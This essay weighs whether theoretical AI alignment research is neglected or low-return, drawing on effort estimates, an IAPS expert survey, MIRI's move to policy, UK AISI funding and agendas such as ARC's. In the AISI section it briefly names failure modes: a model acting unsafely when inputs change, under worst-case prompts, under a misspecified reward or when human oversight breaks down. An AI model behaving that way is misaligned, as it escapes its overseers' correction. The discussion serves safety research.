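| AI safety and alignment, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

The author thinks alignment is harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than Apollo or P versus NP, and guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the work. If the work so far took 10,000 person-years, the middle of the range, the whole job would need 50,000–100,000. If 2,000 people work on it now and the field grows by 20% a year, the rest would take nine to thirteen years, or seven to nine at 40% growth. The author concludes that the field is probably not on track and proposes more than doubling its growth rate.

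These figures are uncertain. The language models' estimates for alignment varied widely, with one ranging from 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and another from 12,000 to 26,000. The projected total also depends directly on the 10–20% figure, which is one person's impression of recent progress.

If alignment is hard, person-years are also a poor measure of its difficulty. P versus NP has received less work than steam-engine safety, but it remains unsolved because nobody has had the right idea. The author accepts that beyond Apollo the spectrum measures how much a problem needs such an idea, and that if alignment needs one, much of the work so far may have been wasted.

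The comparison suggests that theory has received little effort. Theory has had about 200 of the 10,000 person-years if its share is 2%, or 1,000 if its share is 10% because theorists made up more of the field in its early years. Both figures are well below the effort spent on P versus NP, so the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that none exists. This supports the claim that theory is neglected, in the narrow sense that few people have tried, but it gives no reason to expect the next theorist to succeed.

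### How experts rated importance and tractability

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked experts about returns more directly. For *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 experts each rated some of 105 research areas on importance and tractability, with a maximum of 5 for each. IAPS multiplied the two ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

Capability forecasting ranked first in IAPS's *Expert Survey*. Six of the top ten research areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as those related to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Research on interactions between AI systems also ranked consistently high. Overall, the experts favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theory.

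The importance and tractability ratings diverged most clearly in eight areas that the experts considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some of these areas were in applied security, which is practical engineering, so the gap between importance and tractability isn't limited to theoretical work.

These ratings differ from tractability in the ITN framework because the budget is fixed, and ten million dollars would be a much larger percentage increase in effort for an agenda with five people than for one with five hundred. Experts who took the budget literally were therefore rating tractability and neglectedness together, so "promise" would roughly measure the marginal return on a grant of that size.

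The two-year limit heavily penalises slow research. The five-step theory in the earlier example had a 0.4% chance of being finished in that time. An expert could think such a theory well worth starting and still give it the lowest tractability rating. Partial progress might earn a better rating, but early steps towards a theory are hard to recognise.

A five-point scale also can't express large differences. Two experts may give theory the same tractability mark even if one thinks it is five times less tractable than evaluations and the other thinks it is 74 times less tractable. Multiplying the marks for importance and tractability doesn't recover this information. An area marked 5 for importance and 1 for tractability scores 5, and an area marked 3 for both scores 9, whatever the real ratio of their returns.

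The importance ratings may already include credence. An expert who thinks hard worlds are unlikely could rate worst-case theory as unimportant for that reason alone, even if it would be vital in a hard world. Multiplying the survey's scores by one's own credence in a hard world would then count credence twice.

The survey therefore gives modest support to the view that theory has low returns over two years. The evidence would be stronger if the experts' judgments were independent of the field's habits. If Wentworth is right that people who attempt hard problems tend to leave, the experts who remain to be surveyed will favour the work they stayed to do.

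### Leaving: MIRI

MIRI expected a hard world but moved away from technical research. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), a retrospective on the field, Ngo recalls that Soares described MIRI's research in 2015 as a search for what people couldn't solve even if the problem were much easier, which is close to a definition of hard-world research. The organisation count lists ten people in MIRI's agent-foundations work until 2024 and five in its advocacy work since then. If the ten had stayed, the count would include 22 theorists instead of 12.

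In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. It has given two main reasons. The research programme it started in 2017 had largely failed, as it reported at the end of 2020, and it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now argues for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, which would give researchers more time.

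The first reason is about tractability, but only of the approaches MIRI had tried. The second is about time and applies to any slow agenda, even one that would eventually succeed. MIRI did not claim that enough other people were already working on the problem.

Its decision makes sense in terms of marginal returns. In the five-step example, the theory has an 11% chance of being ready if the deadline is five years away and a 56% chance if it is ten. A campaign that won five more years would raise that chance by 45 percentage points, far more than any one researcher could. Someone who is almost certain that alignment is hard may reasonably do no alignment research if they think a campaign has some chance of success.

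MIRI's departure from agent foundations is evidence that returns there are low, but it is only one organisation's judgement. The argument that too little time remains is weak for someone who expects very capable AI around 2050, which leaves them only the failure of one research programme as evidence. Research on agent foundations also continued after MIRI's team ended, with Arb listing ten publications from the following year.

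### Adding: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds theoretical research through its Alignment Project. This includes learning theory, which studies how training determines what a model will do in situations it has not encountered. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that this matters for alignment because a model may score well in training and still act unsafely when its inputs change, when an attacker writes the worst possible prompt, when the reward fails to describe the intended goal, or when human oversight breaks down.

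Several of these failures can happen in intermediate worlds as well as hard ones, so a good theory of generalisation would be useful in both. A funder could therefore support work on it without high credence in a hard world.

AISI's own researchers also work on what Arb calls asymptotic guarantees. They try to prove that a safety method, such as debate, would work if it had enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Such a proof wouldn't guarantee that a real system is safe, since real systems have limited resources, but it could show which methods would fail even under ideal conditions. Arb estimates 5–10 people work on this. AISI also helps fund the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to define mathematically what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person. About three people work on that agenda.

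New funding for agendas this small is close to the experiment described earlier for distinguishing neglect from low returns. Ten more researchers would at least double the staff of either agenda.

It is harder to tell whether good proposals were going unfunded before. The number of applications wouldn't show this, because researchers may apply with work they were already doing. Suppose 300 groups apply and reviewers consider 40 of the proposals good. If 30 of those 40 groups would have done the same research with other money, only ten of the good proposals were neglected. To estimate how many were, a funder would have to ask successful applicants what they would have done without the grant, and find out what happened to the good proposals it turned down.

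AISI's decision to fund this research shows that one well-informed funder thinks more theory is worth paying for. This is some evidence that theory is neglected. It is about the same kind of evidence as MIRI's for low returns, because both are expert judgements made before the results are known.

### Continuing: ARC and other theory groups

Several small groups have carried on with theory. What they would count as progress varies a good deal, as Arb's descriptions show:

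| Agenda | Estimated staff | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations (ARC) | 1–10 | Predictions about a network that are provably at least as accurate as testing it on samples |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | Proofs that a safety method works given enough resources |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | A theory of how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts translate into another's |
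| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | A mathematical definition of alignment between two agents, and training requirements that follow from it |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 | Conditions under which an AI that modifies itself keeps its goals |

ARC's target is the easiest for an outsider to check. Researchers usually estimate how often a network misbehaves by sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and counting the failures. If the network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million tests have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. ARC hopes to calculate such probabilities from the network's structure instead. Its current goal is a method that always does at least as well as sampling, so anyone can compare the two on the same network.

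In 2025, ARC's Eric Neyman wrote about this goal and a related conjecture, the computational no-coincidence principle. The conjecture is roughly that if a network has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random network, the property has an explanation that a computer can check quickly. John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson studied wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture. David Matolcsi published a critique about the obstacles facing ARC's agenda.

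A precise conjecture is useful even if it turns out to be false, because researchers can then stop relying on it. But even if ARC beat sampling on simple networks, it would still be far from estimating the chance that a large model causes a catastrophe. Someone would also have to define "catastrophe" precisely enough to calculate its probability.

Counting publications makes theory look surprisingly productive. Arb lists 65 outputs for its nine theory agendas and 44 for sparse coding, a popular method of breaking a network's activity into recognisable features. If we exclude agent foundations, which has no staffing estimate, and use the midpoint of each staffing range, theorists produced about twice as many outputs per person as sparse coding researchers. But many of the theorists' outputs are forum posts, and some report that an idea does not work. In one, Max Harms describes serious flaws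 in his own proposal for building AI that accepts correction. Such a post can save other people years of work, but it doesn't show how close anyone is to a solution.

Theorists' own impressions are also evidence. Abram Demski, who works on tiling agents, writes that for a decade he saw research partnerships begin with a common project and slowly drift apart, but in the spring of 2025 his and his usual colleagues' separate explorations seemed to have led them to "a shared space". If theorists are starting to agree about what the problem is, a few small agendas could merge into one large enough to reach critical mass. However, Demski is describing his own circle, whose members may have come to agree because they talk to each other often.

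The record of these groups fits both explanations, because a neglected field with good prospects and a field with poor prospects would both probably have a handful of people, some precise conjectures and no solution. ARC's goal could help distinguish between the two better than most, because repeated failure to match sampling even on simple networks would be evidence against the agenda, while success on steadily larger networks would be evidence for it.

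### Ngo's case against marginal reasoning

Ngo's retrospective raises the possibility that reasoning about marginal returns has itself led the field astray. Alignment researchers once hoped to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities. As effective altruism became more influential, Ngo argues, they increasingly justified projects by their expected effects at the margin. But the future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find some scenario in which a favoured project helps. People who stand to gain money or prestige, or who strongly want to matter, will tend to find the scenarios that suit them.

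Ngo's main example of what he calls "pragmatic alignment" is ChatGPT. Its direct predecessor was WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, on the grounds that models able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

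Researchers also defended work on capabilities by appealing to an "overhang". They argued that if developers held back on one input to AI progress, they would later catch up in a sudden and dangerous jump, so it was safer to use up the easy gains early. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever input they wanted to work on, and assumed that something else would hold progress back. Once they had justified speeding up algorithms, investment and public interest, little was left to slow progress.

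Some of this history is disputed. Christiano, who worked on training from human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that this method mattered little for ChatGPT and that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo replies that human raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. He isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he objects that people worked so effectively towards the opposite of what they said they wanted.

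In the discussion of his series, one reader offered the simpler explanation that capabilities may just have been much easier to advance than alignment, in which case the outcome doesn't show that researchers reasoned badly. Another pointed out that rules are open to rationalisation too, since people can choose the ethical principles that suit their careers. A third answered that a community's rules are at least harder to change than its forecasts.

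#### When research brings the deadline closer

Ngo's history points to a drawback that the earlier calculations left out. If research aimed at easier worlds also speeds up AI, it leaves less time for hard-world theory. If very capable AI is ten years away and a project brings it forward by one month, the chance of finishing the five-step theory in time falls by about 0.7 percentage points. With 75% credence in a hard world and 20% in an intermediate one, the project would have to raise the chance of success in the intermediate world by about 2.7 percentage points to offset that loss.

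That assumes the theory would work once finished. If it has a one-in-ten chance of working, the break-even figure drops to about 0.3 points, which a good project might achieve. People who think theory is hopeless therefore have less reason to worry about this drawback, but faster development could also leave less time for methods suited to intermediate worlds.

#### Is agent foundations neglected?

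Ngo is now enthusiastic about agent foundations because he thinks one use of it has been neglected. In his view, MIRI and Christiano both treated an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch, so they overlooked using it to align neural networks that other people had built without it. If he is right, researchers passed over a promising approach because of how they framed the choice.

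People who know the field disagree about its prospects. One early contributor to agent foundations wrote in the discussion that it has little connection to current AI systems and called it "only" a very enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. Another participant doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics. The reply was that physics must also have looked hopelessly messy before Newton, and that only a few people have come close to seriously trying to find such a theory, compared with the enormous effort spent improving deep learning.

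Ngo's account makes neglect more plausible by showing how able, well-meaning researchers could have abandoned a line of work for bad reasons, but he does not estimate what that work would have achieved. His warning about motivated reasoning also applies to theorists, who can just as easily imagine a future in which their favourite mathematics turns out to be essential.
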